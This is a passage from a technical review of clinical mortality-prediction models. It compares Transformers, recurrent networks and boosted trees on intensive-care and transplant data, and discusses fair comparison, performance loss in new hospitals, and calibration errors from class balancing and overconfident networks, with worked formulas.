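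An apparent advantage of the architecture disappeared with the better representation. The earlier study had concluded that the model should use separate weights for different kinds of links, such as those to vital signs and those to laboratory tests. Separate weights did raise the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.009 with the old representation, but with the new one, a simpler model with shared weights was just as good in MIMIC-IV. The separate weights had probably helped the model distinguish between kinds of variables. Similarly, in Shickel and colleagues' comparison, a GRU with a good embedding matched their Transformer.

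The earlier study also used a weak baseline, a logistic regression that pooled statistics from different variables and had an AUROC of 0.769. A properly built version scored between 0.870 and 0.888 on the new MIMIC-IV test sets. The test patients differ, but this increase is far larger than the effect of the leak. Poor baselines can mislead readers more than leaked information does, and they are harder to notice because the new model has no error to find.

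### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison gives each model the same information, though not necessarily in the same format, because boosted trees need summaries where a Transformer can use a sequence. In the Bern benchmark, the Transformer's lead in AUROC over LightGBM was 0.020 when LightGBM had only the latest values, but 0.003 when it also had summaries of the first day. Reporting only the larger figure would overstate the benefit of attention, since LightGBM can do nearly as well with summaries such as averages and minimums.

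Researchers should also put similar effort into tuning every model. They usually spend weeks on a model they invented, but may run its rivals with default settings. Because deaths are rare, researchers often give them extra weight in training. When Yèche and colleagues did this, the Transformer's AUPRC for mortality fell by 0.026 and its AUROC didn't change. That one setting changed AUPRC by more than the 0.016 gap between the Transformer and LightGBM. Uddin and colleagues checked for unequal tuning by also tuning their gradient boosting, which made almost no difference.

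To be compared, models must also be tested on the same patients. Wang and colleagues and Uddin and colleagues both started with 65,366 first stays in MIMIC-IV. Wang and colleagues kept all of them and predicted from the first day, and 10.8% of the patients died in hospital. Uddin and colleagues kept only patients still in intensive care after 48 hours, of whom 13.4% died. This excluded 1,994 patients who had died in the unit before then and more than 31,000 who left it early and survived. We therefore can't tell which model is better by comparing the AUPRC of 0.585 in one study with the 0.616 in the other.

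Finally, researchers need to train each model several times. In the Bern benchmark, the GRU's AUPRC had a standard deviation of 0.016 across seeds, more than twice the Transformer's lead of 0.007 over the GRU. With one run each, either model could easily have come first. Repeated runs measure only the variation from training, so researchers also need a confidence interval for the difference between models to account for the choice of test patients.

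The table applies these conditions to the studies that compared an attention-based model with several rivals.

| Study | Information given to simpler rivals | Tuning | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shickel and colleagues | Same entries for one GRU; no boosted trees | None | None reported |
| Yèche and colleagues | Latest values and summaries for LightGBM; full sequence for recurrent models | Random search for every model | Ten seeds |
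| Gao, Zhu and colleagues | Current values only for boosted trees; full sequence for recurrent models | Systematic search | Ten folds |
| Wang and colleagues | Same scores in table form; no recurrent model | Automatic training of rivals; several language models tried for ALFIA | One seed |
| Uddin and colleagues | Six summaries per variable for boosted trees; hourly values for GRU-D | Fixed settings, with a tuned version as a check | Five seeds |

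The Bern benchmark comes closest to a fair test of a Transformer against both recurrent models and boosted trees. The Transformer was slightly better than the recurrent models on both measures, and it and LightGBM each ranked first on one. All the patients came from one hospital, and the researchers had to split them at random because the public data don't include admission dates.

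## Tests in hospitals the model was not trained on

In the intensive-care benchmarks, the best models often differed by less than 0.02 in AUROC. Moving a model to another hospital usually lowers its AUROC by more than that, and can also change which model ranks first. This happens because of cohort shift, which means that the new hospital's patients, measurements or care differ from those in the training data.

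### What changes from one hospital to the next

Hospitals differ most visibly in case mix, the range of patients they treat. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, compared intensive-care databases from Amsterdam, Bern and the United States. Surgical patients made up 72% of admissions in Amsterdam, while medical patients made up 79% in eICU, a US database. Many surgical patients spend only a night in intensive care after a planned operation. A model trained mainly on them has few examples of medical patients, such as an 80-year-old with pneumonia.

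Case mix can also change the AUROC of a model that works equally well everywhere. A unit that treats both routine surgical patients and people in septic shock produces more pairs of patients that are easy to rank than a unit that admits only very sick patients. Moser and colleagues measured differences in case mix by training a second model to predict whether a patient came from the unit held out for testing or from the other units. If this model does no better than chance, the units treat similar patients.

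Hospitals also differ in how often they run tests. One unit may measure lactate in every routine blood sample, while another does so only when a doctor suspects shock. In the second unit, having a lactate result at all is a warning sign. A model trained on the second unit's data could therefore overestimate the risk for ordinary patients in the first.

Coding differences arise when databases record the same thing in different ways. A creatinine of 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L, so a missed unit conversion would make every patient appear to have kidney failure. Researchers can catch that error easily, but some differences cannot be fully corrected. Rockenschaub and colleagues identified suspected infections in the Amsterdam and Boston data by looking for antibiotics together with a laboratory culture. The Bern and eICU data lacked usable culture results, so they had to rely on antibiotics alone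 there.

Treatment affects what a measurement means. A normal blood pressure is reassuring in a patient who needs no drugs, but much less so in one who needs high doses of noradrenaline to maintain it. If a model's inputs include blood pressure but not these drugs, its predictions will depend on how early the local doctors start them.

Finally, death rates vary between datasets. Among patients who stayed at least 30 hours, 5.5% died in intensive care in eICU and 15.8% in Amsterdam. A model that flags 80% of the patients who die and 10% of those who survive could have the same AUROC in both datasets, but 60% of the patients it flags would die at Amsterdam's death rate and only 32% at eICU's.

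These differences usually occur together. A test in a new hospital therefore shows the total loss, but rarely the cause.

### The average loss in intensive care

*Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 39 tested a model in a hospital that had not contributed training data. Of the 214 studies that predicted death, 14 (6.5%) did so.

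On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower in the new hospitals (95% credible interval 0.017 to 0.064). For a model with an AUROC of 0.85, that removes about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. Changes ranged from a fall of 0.32 to a rise of 0.14. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 39% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9%. The review found no evidence that the drop differed between mortality models and others. The AUROC of a 2019 mortality model by Shickel and colleagues fell by only 0.01 between another US hospital and MIMIC, whereas that of a model for bloodstream infections fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 between MIMIC and an Israeli hospital.

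A model shouldn't perform much better in a hospital it wasn't trained on, so a rise in AUROC of 0.05 or more suggests that the new patients were easier to rank. Easier patients can also hide a loss in performance. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU. Its AUROC rose from 0.749 on eICU to 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV reached 0.824 there. They therefore recommend also training a model on the new hospital's data to show what was achievable.

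The true average loss could be larger than 0.037, because the review covers only models that were tested in other hospitals, and researchers may be more likely to run such tests when they expect a model to transfer well. In addition, 31 of the 39 studies used the MIMIC database, the eICU database or both. Both contain only American patients, and MIMIC comes from a single hospital in Boston, so good results on them don't show that a model works in other countries.

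The AUROC may also understate how much less useful a model becomes at a new hospital. The review cites a 2019 competition on sepsis prediction in which the models' AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital. But on a measure that rewarded timely alarms and penalised false ones, the models scored worse there than making no predictions would have.

In a later meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, mortality models had higher AUROCs in single-centre studies than in multicentre studies. This supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because the comparison involves different models and patients.

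### Liver models tested unchanged in Toronto

Gao and colleagues ran the clearest test of a Transformer in transplant patients, but they predicted graft failure rather than death. They trained six types of model on SRTR, the US transplant registry, and tested five of them on patients at UHN in Toronto.

The US data provided 263 input values per patient, few of which were available in Toronto. Gao and colleagues first fitted a Cox regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of less useful variables. From the variables with the largest weights, they chose six common blood tests: bilirubin, albumin, creatinine, INR and the liver enzymes ALT and AST. A Cox model using these six gave a simple score:

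score = 20.42 × bilirubin − 5.69 × albumin + 5.05 × ALT + 2.88 × creatinine + 2.14 × AST + 1.55 × INR

Each value is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A recipient with bilirubin one standard deviation above average, albumin one below, and all other results average scores 26.1. A recipient with ALT two standard deviations above average and all other results average scores 10.1 and so ranks lower.

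The table gives the time-dependent concordance index, averaged over several prediction times and periods.

| Model | Visits used for a prediction | SRTR, all inputs | SRTR, six tests | Toronto, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | Latest | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.847 |
| Random survival forest | Latest | 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.840 |
| DeepSurv | Latest | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| DeepHit | Latest | 0.835 | 0.828 | 0.749 |
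| Recurrent model | All so far | 0.811 | 0.785 | Not tested |
| Transformer | All so far | 0.820 | 0.819 | 0.776 |

With six tests, the Transformer and the Cox model tied in the United States, and both scored well above the recurrent model. In Toronto, the Cox model scored 0.071 higher than the Transformer. Their 95% confidence intervals (0.832 to 0.862 for the Cox model and 0.760 to 0.790 for the Transformer) do not overlap, although only 179 Toronto patients had a graft failure.

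Tests within the United States did not reveal this problem, but every region tested had contributed training data. The Transformer's index ranged from 0.799 to 0.854 across the transplant network's 11 regions, and it was the best of the five models in the region where the Cox model did worst.

The fall from 0.819 to 0.776 probably understates how much worse the Transformer did in Toronto. The Cox model's index rose by 0.028 there, so Toronto's patients may have been easier to rank with these tests, perhaps because its clinics see recipients more often and so have more recent results. Relative to the Cox model, the Transformer's index fell by 0.071.

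The difference in visit schedules is an obvious possible cause. A recipient who comes every two months for five years has 30 visits, whereas the US registry would record six. The Transformer had learned from changes over a year and then had to interpret changes over weeks. A small rise in bilirubin might matter much more if it happened over a month than over a year.

However, DeepHit, which uses only the latest results, fell by 0.079, more than the Transformer did. A change in the spacing of earlier visits can't directly explain that drop. The visit schedule may still have contributed to the Transformer's drop, but something else must have affected DeepHit and could have affected the Transformer too.

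Missing test results are another possible cause. In the US follow-up data, AST was missing 98.9% of the time, INR 87.4%, albumin 70.4% and ALT 69.2%. Gao and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's last known result or, if there was none, the average of the training patients. AST was therefore nearly constant for most US recipients. A neural network had little data to learn what a high AST means, so its predictions could be erratic in a hospital that measures AST regularly. The Cox score limits such errors because it gives AST a small weight and a linear effect. Retraining the models without AST and INR would test this explanation.

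DeepHit fits Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the most complex models did best in the United States, where they were trained, and were the most vulnerable elsewhere. Some other models don't fit it. The Transformer wasn't among the best in the United States. The random survival forest, which combined 500 decision trees, did slightly better in Toronto than in the United States. The performance of DeepSurv, which replaces the weighted sum in Cox regression with a small neural network, also didn't drop much in Toronto.

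The simple scores had mixed results. ALBI, which uses only albumin and bilirubin, rose from 0.793 in the United States to 0.836 in Toronto. MELD stayed near 0.70, and a version with weights refitted to the US data fell from 0.761 to 0.737. The choice of blood tests seems to have mattered at least as much as the simplicity of the formula.

By contrast, the Transformer that Nitski and colleagues fine-tuned on Toronto patients did about as well there as in the United States. The two studies suggest that a Transformer trained on US data can work in Toronto after fine-tuning but may do poorly without it. The comparison isn't exact, because the studies differ in their outcomes, inputs and performance measures. Fine-tuning Gao and colleagues' Transformer on some of the Toronto patients and testing it on the rest would show how much of the lost performance can be recovered.

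### Diagnosis codes in Boston and elsewhere

The ranking of models also changed between hospitals in an intensive-care study by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Deep learning-based in-hospital mortality prediction*. Their models predicted death in hospital from age, sex, the diagnosis codes of the current and earlier intensive-care stays, and the time between stays, without using blood tests or vital signs. The models included an ordinary Transformer, three recurrent models and the Informer, a Transformer variant designed for long sequences.

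Yan and colleagues trained the models on 7,546 patients in MIMIC-IV. The Informer had the highest AUROC both on 1,887 other patients from the same database (0.95) and in MIMIC-III (0.858). In eICU, an LSTM was best with 0.802 (95% confidence interval 0.774 to 0.828), followed by the Transformer and a combination of all five models. The Informer did relatively poorly there.

The figures 0.95 and 0.802 come from different architectures, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much any one model's performance fell. Yan and colleagues also restricted the MIMIC-IV records to a two-year period for the eICU test, because the eICU database covers only two years. The shorter histories may have removed the Informer's advantage.

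MIMIC-III comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV, so it is not data from a new hospital either. It covers 2001 to 2012 and overlaps with MIMIC-IV from 2008 onwards, so some patients could be in both the training data and the test data. The result of 0.858 is therefore closer to temporal validation, and any patient overlap would make it too favourable.

The Informer's performance still fell by 0.09 within one hospital. Changes in coding may partly explain this. Yan and colleagues converted newer ICD-10 diagnosis codes to older ICD-9 codes where they could, but kept the ICD-10 codes that had no reliable match. The model may have learned to use codes that are absent from the older records.

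Using codes from the current stay causes a more basic problem, leakage, because most of them wouldn't be available to a doctor on the first day. The three AUROCs therefore don't show how well the models would work early in a stay.

It is also unclear which patients the results apply to. According to the text, the models are suitable for people with one or several intensive-care admissions, and the study included both groups. But the table of patient characteristics starts at two admissions. For eICU, the patients with two to eight admissions add up to 6,464, the size of the whole test group, which leaves no one with a single admission. In MIMIC-IV, only 123 of the 9,433 patients are unaccounted for. If the table is right, the study tested the models almost entirely on returning patients, who are a minority in most intensive-care units.

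### Training on several hospitals

Adding hospitals to the training data should help a model ignore purely local patterns. Rockenschaub and colleagues tested this with a GRU, a temporal convolutional network and a Transformer, using eICU, MIMIC-IV and databases from Amsterdam and Bern. The models used 52 variables from the first 24 hours to predict death in intensive care. They excluded patients who died or left within 30 hours so that cases with an already obvious outcome wouldn't inflate the models' performance.

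The table shows the Transformer's AUROCs for mortality. The results in bold come from models trained and tested on the same database.

| Trained on | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | **0.816** | 0.717 | 0.734 | 0.736 |
| Bern | 0.715 | **0.844** | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| eICU | 0.799 | 0.774 | **0.845** | 0.826 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.796 | 0.763 | 0.807 | **0.854** |
| The three other databases | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.824 | 0.827 |
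| All four databases | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.855 |

Models trained in Amsterdam or Bern did badly elsewhere, including in the other European hospital. Models trained on US data transferred better, but they also had far more patients to learn from, so the table can't show whether they transferred better because of the size of the databases or the kind of patient.

On each database, a Transformer trained on the other three did at least as well as the best Transformer trained on just one of them. In Amsterdam, it also outperformed the Transformer trained on local patients. Pooling was less reliable for the GRU. The pooled GRU matched or slightly exceeded the best single-source GRU in Amsterdam and eICU, but was 0.023 worse in Bern and 0.009 worse in MIMIC-IV.

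The GRU outperformed the Transformer in all 12 combinations of one training database and a different test database, with an average AUROC of 0.789 compared with 0.757. When the models were tested on the database they were trained on, the averages were 0.856 and 0.840, so the GRU's lead doubled from 0.016 to 0.032 in a new database. Training on three databases reduced the lead to 0.006. This fits the idea that a Transformer trained on one database learns more patterns specific to it than a GRU does, and benefits more from varied training data.

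Tuning could also explain part of the gap. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried only ten random combinations of settings for each type of model. They used code from the Bern benchmark by Yèche and colleagues. The Transformer slightly outperformed the GRU in that benchmark, but the GRU was ahead by 0.015 in Rockenschaub and colleagues' Bern data.

Training on more hospitals does not guarantee better predictions in a new one. eICU covers 208 hospitals and MIMIC-IV only one, yet the Transformers trained on them had almost the same AUROC in Amsterdam (0.799 and 0.796). In Bern, the eICU model was ahead by only 0.011. American hospitals may have so much in common that training on more of them helps little in Switzerland. Earlier researchers who divided eICU by US region found hardly any loss in performance between regions, probably because the many training hospitals always included one similar to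 the test hospital.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to make models work in new hospitals. One of them, VREx, penalises a model for doing better in some training hospitals than in others:

total error = average error across hospitals + λ × variance of the errors between hospitals

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model with an error of 0.3 in each of three hospitals has a lower VREx loss than one with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, although their average errors are the same. Another method, GroupDRO, gives more weight to the hospital where the model currently does worst.

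None of the five methods consistently outperformed ordinary training on the pooled data. For mortality in MIMIC-IV, GroupDRO raised the GRU's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.848, while Fishr lowered it to 0.690. Three training databases provide little information about which patterns hold everywhere. The methods might do better with more databases, but ordinary training would probably improve too.

### Adding a small amount of local data

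A Korean study of emergency patients shows that the best choice of inputs can depend on whether local data are available. In *Development and validation of a transformer model-based early warning score*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on data from 414,748 patients at one hospital, with predictions updated every 15 minutes. The models predicted five events within the next 24 hours, including septic shock and admission to intensive care, but did not predict death.

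The full version used six vital signs and seven laboratory values, and a smaller version used only the vital signs. In Korea, the full version was slightly better for every outcome. Chang and colleagues then tested both on emergency patients in Boston, before and after fine-tuning them on 1% or 5% of the Boston data. They reported that the 1% sample had about 1,600 patients. The Boston data did not record cardiac arrests, so they could test only the other four outcomes.

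| AUROC in Boston | Version | No local data | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | Full | 0.847 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| | Vital signs | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Breathing support | Full | 0.759 | 0.875 | 0.897 |
| | Vital signs | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.870 |
| Admission to intensive care | Full | 0.777 | 0.851 | 0.863 |
| | Vital signs | 0.815 | 0.846 | 0.855 |
| Septic shock | Full | 0.872 | 0.903 | 0.901 |
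| | Vital signs | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.911 |

Without fine-tuning on local data, the vital-signs version had a higher AUROC than the full version for all four outcomes, by 0.033 to 0.078. After fine-tuning on 1% of the data, the full version, which includes laboratory values, did better on three of the four. With 5%, each version did better on two, so the evidence that laboratory values help after fine-tuning is mixed. It is strongest for breathing support, where fine-tuning on 5% raised the full version's AUROC by 0.138.

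The full version may have done poorly at first because of how Chang and colleagues handled missing values. They rescaled each measurement to between 0 and 1, then replaced missing values with 0, which is also the lowest possible result. Staff measure vital signs in almost every emergency patient, but they order a lactate or arterial blood test only for some. The full version could therefore learn the Korean hospital's test-ordering patterns, which would make its predictions less accurate in Boston. Fine-tuning lets the model learn the new hospital's patterns.

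Fine-tuning on a small sample can also worsen predictions. When the vital-signs version was fine-tuned on 1% of the data, its AUROC for septic shock fell from 0.905 to 0.878, perhaps because so few of the 1,600 patients developed the condition.

Transformers and boosted trees had performed similarly in Korea, but Chang and colleagues argue that Transformers have an advantage because they can be fine-tuned. A hospital can also train a boosted-tree model from scratch on its own patients, so a study would have to compare the two using the same local sample to show an advantage.

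### A favourable case with a very large cohort

The Transformer that transferred most successfully was trained on far more patients than most hospitals have. In *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) present TRisk, which uses a heart-failure patient's past diagnoses, drugs and procedures to predict death within 36 months. They trained it on 304,152 patients from 1,063 English general practices and tested it on 99,382 patients from 355 others.

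In the test practices, TRisk had a concordance index of 0.845, compared with 0.728 for a Cox model based on MAGGIC, an established heart-failure score. This gap is weak evidence that attention improves prediction, because TRisk could use more than 4,000 different codes, while the Cox model had about a dozen variables and lacked direct measurements of how well the heart pumps. A recurrent model or boosted trees with the same codes would have been a better comparison. The test practices were also similar to the training practices, since all of them belong to the same national health service.

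For a harder test in the United States, Rao and colleagues identified 21,767 heart-failure patients in MIMIC-IV and translated their diagnosis, drug and procedure codes into the coding systems used in England. They fine-tuned TRisk on 40% of these patients and tested it on the other 60%, where its concordance index was 0.802 (95% confidence interval 0.789 to 0.816). Fine-tuning added about 0.04, so the English model would have scored roughly 0.76 without it.

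The fine-tuned model also outperformed a TRisk model trained only on the Boston patients, which shows that the original training data helped. About 8,700 patients were too few to train this Transformer from scratch, but enough to adapt one already trained on a much larger group.

TRisk also seems to have learned more than local coding habits. Seven of the ten records that contributed most to its predictions in England were also among the top ten in Boston, and cancers and liver failure were important in both places. However, the Boston analysis used the fine-tuned model, so some of the agreement may come from local training.

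### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Using fewer inputs is the easiest way to help a model work in a new hospital. In Gao and colleagues' study, reducing 263 input values to six lowered the Transformer's concordance index in the United States by only 0.001. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of a European university hospital and MIMIC-IV, found that simpler models, such as logistic regression, transferred more reliably than XGBoost or a neural network, but it didn't include a Transformer. Some variables became unreliable when models were transferred because the two hospitals collected data differently, which is a good reason to leave those variables out.

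Simpler models can still do poorly in new hospitals, though. Using fewer inputs protects a model against unfamiliar measurements, but not against differences in patients or treatment. Gao and colleagues' Transformer used only six blood tests and did poorly in Toronto. In Uddin and colleagues' study, logistic regression lost far more performance than gradient boosting when models trained on Boston data were tested on eICU. Moser and colleagues' logistic regression, with five well-chosen predictors, performed unevenly across 24 intensive-care units. They estimated that 53% to 85% of the variation in its performance measures reflected real differences between units rather than chance.

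There is good evidence, mainly from Rockenschaub and colleagues' experiments, that training on more hospitals helps models predict death. It works less well when the outcome depends on local decisions. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* describes models trained on data from many institutions to predict whether a child in hospital would need intensive care. These models did much worse at a single new hospital, while models trained at that hospital with the same method did very well. Whether a child moves to intensive care depends on available beds and nurses and on local rules, as well as on illness. Death is a more uniform outcome, although decisions to stop treatment also vary between hospitals.

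Local fine-tuning has the most direct evidence for Transformers. It improved TRisk and, for most outcomes, the Korean emergency models. The Toronto liver results are also consistent with a benefit from fine-tuning. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' experiments, adding the test hospital's data to the training set gave the Transformer its best results in all four databases, although this was joint training rather than fine-tuning.

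The hospitals that most need an outside model often have the fewest patients. In the Netherlands, three hospitals use a commercial model that predicts death and readmission after intensive care and relies on each hospital's own data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* notes that working with local data takes time and money, and that hospitals with little data may not reach the performance they want. A unit with 500 stays a year and a death rate of 7% records 35 deaths a year. It would take three years to record about 100, and would have to set some of those aside to test the model.

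For such a unit, a simple model that uses a few routine measurements and was trained on data from many hospitals is the safer choice. A large hospital can reasonably try fine-tuning a Transformer if it also trains a simple model on the same local patients and compares the two. None of these studies tested all three remedies on the same Transformer, so their combined effect is unclear.

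## Calibration and what distorts it

The tests in new hospitals mostly measured how well the models ranked patients by risk. That is enough for a unit that always reviews the same number of patients, because halving every predicted risk would not change which patients it reviews. When Uddin and colleagues flagged the 10% of eICU patients with the highest predicted risks, the group contained 40% of the deaths, and 48% of those flagged died.

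A fixed threshold also works only if the probabilities are correct. Among the ten invented patients, dividing every risk by ten kept the ranking but left nobody above the 20% threshold. Transplant doctors have a similar problem when they weigh a candidate's risk of dying without a new liver against the risk of dying after surgery. If the two risks come from different models, they are comparable only if both are correct.

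### Training on equal numbers of deaths and survivors

Most patients survive, so a model can achieve a low training error by predicting survival for nearly everyone. Many researchers therefore balance the training data until half of the patients are deaths. They discard survivors (undersampling), repeat the deaths (oversampling), or draw from the two groups with equal probability. This inflates the predicted risks, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. For a patient with record x, in a population with death rate π:

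odds of death = P(x | died) / P(x | survived) × π / (1 − π)

The first fraction is how much more common such a record is among patients who died than among survivors. In balanced data, π is one half, so the last term equals 1 and the model learns the first fraction alone. To recover the real odds, the analyst multiplies by the missing term:

true odds = model odds × π / (1 − π)

In Yan and colleagues' data, 19.1% of the MIMIC-IV patients and 9.5% of the eICU patients died. A model output of 0.80 means odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Multiplying by the odds of death in MIMIC-IV gives true odds of 4 × 0.191 / 0.809 = 0.94, which is a risk of 0.94 / 1.94 = 0.49. The same calculation for eICU gives true odds of 4 × 0.095 / 0.905 = 0.42, which is a risk of 0.30.

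| Output of a model trained on balanced data | True risk where 19.1% die | True risk where 9.5% die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 19% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 49% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 82% | 67% |

In a balanced model, an output of 0.50 always corresponds to a calibrated risk equal to the death rate. Flagging patients above 0.50 is therefore the same as flagging patients above the death rate with a calibrated model. This is why balancing seems to make a model more sensitive. Lowering a calibrated model's threshold to the death rate would have the same effect without distorting the probabilities.

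On the log-odds scale, the correction adds ln(π / (1 − π)) to every prediction. Balancing should therefore shift only the calibration intercept, without changing the ranking or the calibration slope. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with and without balancing, so their results can be used to check the formula.

| Outcome | Model | Share with the outcome | Shift the formula predicts | Intercept, original data | Intercept after undersampling |
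|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | Gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 |
| Obstructed coronary arteries | Logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes | Neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 |

In all four cases, the intercept's shift was within 0.1 of the prediction. The prediction was poor for low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, where the intercept fell by 0.90 instead of the predicted 2.24. That model's Brier score suggests its test set had a far higher event rate than the stated 9.6%, which would make the expected shift smaller.

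For deaths in intensive care, undersampling lowered the AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.88 but worsened the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have given a better Brier score, 0.044. Andersen and colleagues tried three balancing methods across ten datasets, and none consistently improved the ranking by risk.

The formula assumes that only the death rate differs between the training data and the ward. Patients who died must have the same mix of records in both places, and so must survivors. Discarding survivors at random satisfies this condition, but a popular method called SMOTE violates it by creating artificial patients from the averaged measurements of similar real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) applied the formula to boosted trees trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The expected calibration error, which is the average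 gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients with similar predictions, was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it.

Repeating the deaths (oversampling) can also make predictions too extreme instead of uniformly too high, in which case the formula would overcorrect them. In Andersen and colleagues' intensive-care data, oversampling lowered the intercept to only −0.91 but also cut the slope from 0.87 to 0.66. A likely reason is that a flexible model memorises patients who are repeated many times in its training data.

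### What the error costs at one threshold

Net benefit shows the practical cost of wrong probabilities. Its general formula, for a threshold t, is:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

At a threshold of 20%, t / (1 − t) is a quarter.

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 95 die. A model trained on balanced data and then corrected flags 150 patients at the 20% threshold, including 60 who die, for a net benefit of (60 − 90 × ¼) / 1,000 = 0.038. Without the correction, an output of 0.20 corresponds to a true risk of 2.6%, so the same model flags 600 patients, including 93 who die, for a net benefit of (93 − 507 × ¼) / 1,000 = −0.034. Reviewing nobody has a net benefit of 0, so the staff would be better off without the uncorrected model, even though it ranks patients as well as the corrected one.

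A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. Uddin and colleagues drew such curves after correcting their graph model's probabilities. In the latest MIMIC-IV patients, the graph model and gradient boosting had almost the same net benefit at every threshold from 5% to 50%, and both did much better than SAPS II. These curves don't establish that either model would help patients, because the researchers didn't specify what staff would do after an alarm.

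### The claim that balancing improves calibration

Yan and colleagues trained their diagnosis-code models on batches with equal numbers of deaths and survivors. They say this improved both ranking and calibration, but they present no results for models trained without balancing, so their study doesn't test the claim. The formula and Andersen and colleagues' experiments both suggest the opposite.

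Yan and colleagues' calibration curves are puzzling. In the two Boston databases, the curve of their best model, the Informer, lay close to the diagonal, where predicted and observed risks agree. Without correction, it should have been far from the diagonal, because only about 49% of patients with an output of 0.80 would have died. They may have corrected the outputs in a step they don't describe, or they may have balanced the test patients as well as the training patients. They write that the balancing method reduced the imbalance in all three databases, although they trained on only one, which gives some support to the second explanation. A curve from balanced test data would describe an artificial population in which half of the patients die.

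In eICU, most of the curves moved away from the diagonal, especially for medium risks. Some error was likely even if the models were well calibrated in Boston, because the death rate in eICU was half as high. If nothing else differed, a patient whose correct risk was 49% in Boston would have a risk of 30% in eICU. Yan and colleagues advise caution in using the models' probabilities in new populations.

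### Overconfident networks

Neural networks can be miscalibrated even when their training data contain the real share of deaths. Training minimises a penalty of −ln(p) for a patient who died and −ln(1 − p) for a survivor, where p is the predicted risk of death. For a patient who died, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 reduces the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. A large network can learn to classify nearly all its training patients correctly, after which further training reduces the penalty mainly by pushing the predictions closer to 0 or 1.

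New patients are less predictable than the ones the network was trained on. If it gives ten new patients a 0.99 risk of death and one survives, that patient alone adds a log-loss penalty of 4.6. This overconfidence produces a calibration slope below 1, whereas balancing deaths and survivors in training mainly shifts the intercept. Researchers can limit overconfidence by stopping training when the error on held-out patients no longer improves.

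Kumar and colleagues found that Temporal Fusion Nexus, their hybrid model for kidney recipients, was overconfident. Among patients given an 80% risk of losing the graft within 90 days, about 70% lost it. Among those given an 80% risk of rejection, about 60% had one. Platt scaling, a simple method of recalibration, brought predicted and observed risks closer together for both outcomes. It lowered the Brier score from 0.054 to 0.039 for graft loss and from 0.060 to 0.042 for rejection. Kumar and colleagues report no calibration results for death.

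The researchers attribute the miscalibration to the small number of graft losses and rejections, and say that oversampling reduced it. Oversampling could equally have contributed to it, though probably not in the simple way that the formula describes. Few recipients lose a graft within 90 days, so if it had acted that way, an output of 0.80 would have corresponded to a much lower risk than 70%.

The Transformer that predicts death from intensive-care notes in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* overestimated the odds of death about fourfold. Its calibration slope was close to ideal at 0.92, but its intercept was −1.47. The LSTM for vital signs had a less serious error, with an intercept of −0.33 and a slope of 0.87.

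Transformers can be well calibrated. *Transformer-based deep learning model for real-time prediction of intraoperative hypotension* describes one that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Its expected calibration error for predictions five minutes ahead was 0.007, about the same as XGBoost's, and its errors stayed small in patients from a second database. This suggests that attention itself doesn't cause overconfidence, but low blood pressure is a very different outcome from death, so the result doesn't show how well a mortality model will be calibrated.

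### Three ways to recalibrate

The simplest repair is an intercept-only update, which adds the same number to every prediction on the log-odds scale:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk)

The analyst chooses *a* so that the new risks add up to the number of deaths observed. This requires only the model's predictions for a group of local patients and the total number who died. It corrects a model whose predictions are consistently too high or too low, including one trained on balanced data. But with one year's data, a unit with 35 deaths a year could at best estimate the correction to the odds to within a factor of about 1.4.

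Platt scaling also estimates a slope:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

It can therefore correct predictions that are too extreme. The analyst needs each patient's outcome, and enough deaths among both low-risk and high-risk patients to estimate b.

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It sorts patients by predicted risk and merges neighbouring groups wherever the death rate falls as predicted risk rises. Suppose four patients have predicted risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and only the second and fourth die. The method merges the middle two and returns risks of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Risks of 0 and 1 are far too extreme to base on one patient each, so the method needs many deaths across the whole range of risk.

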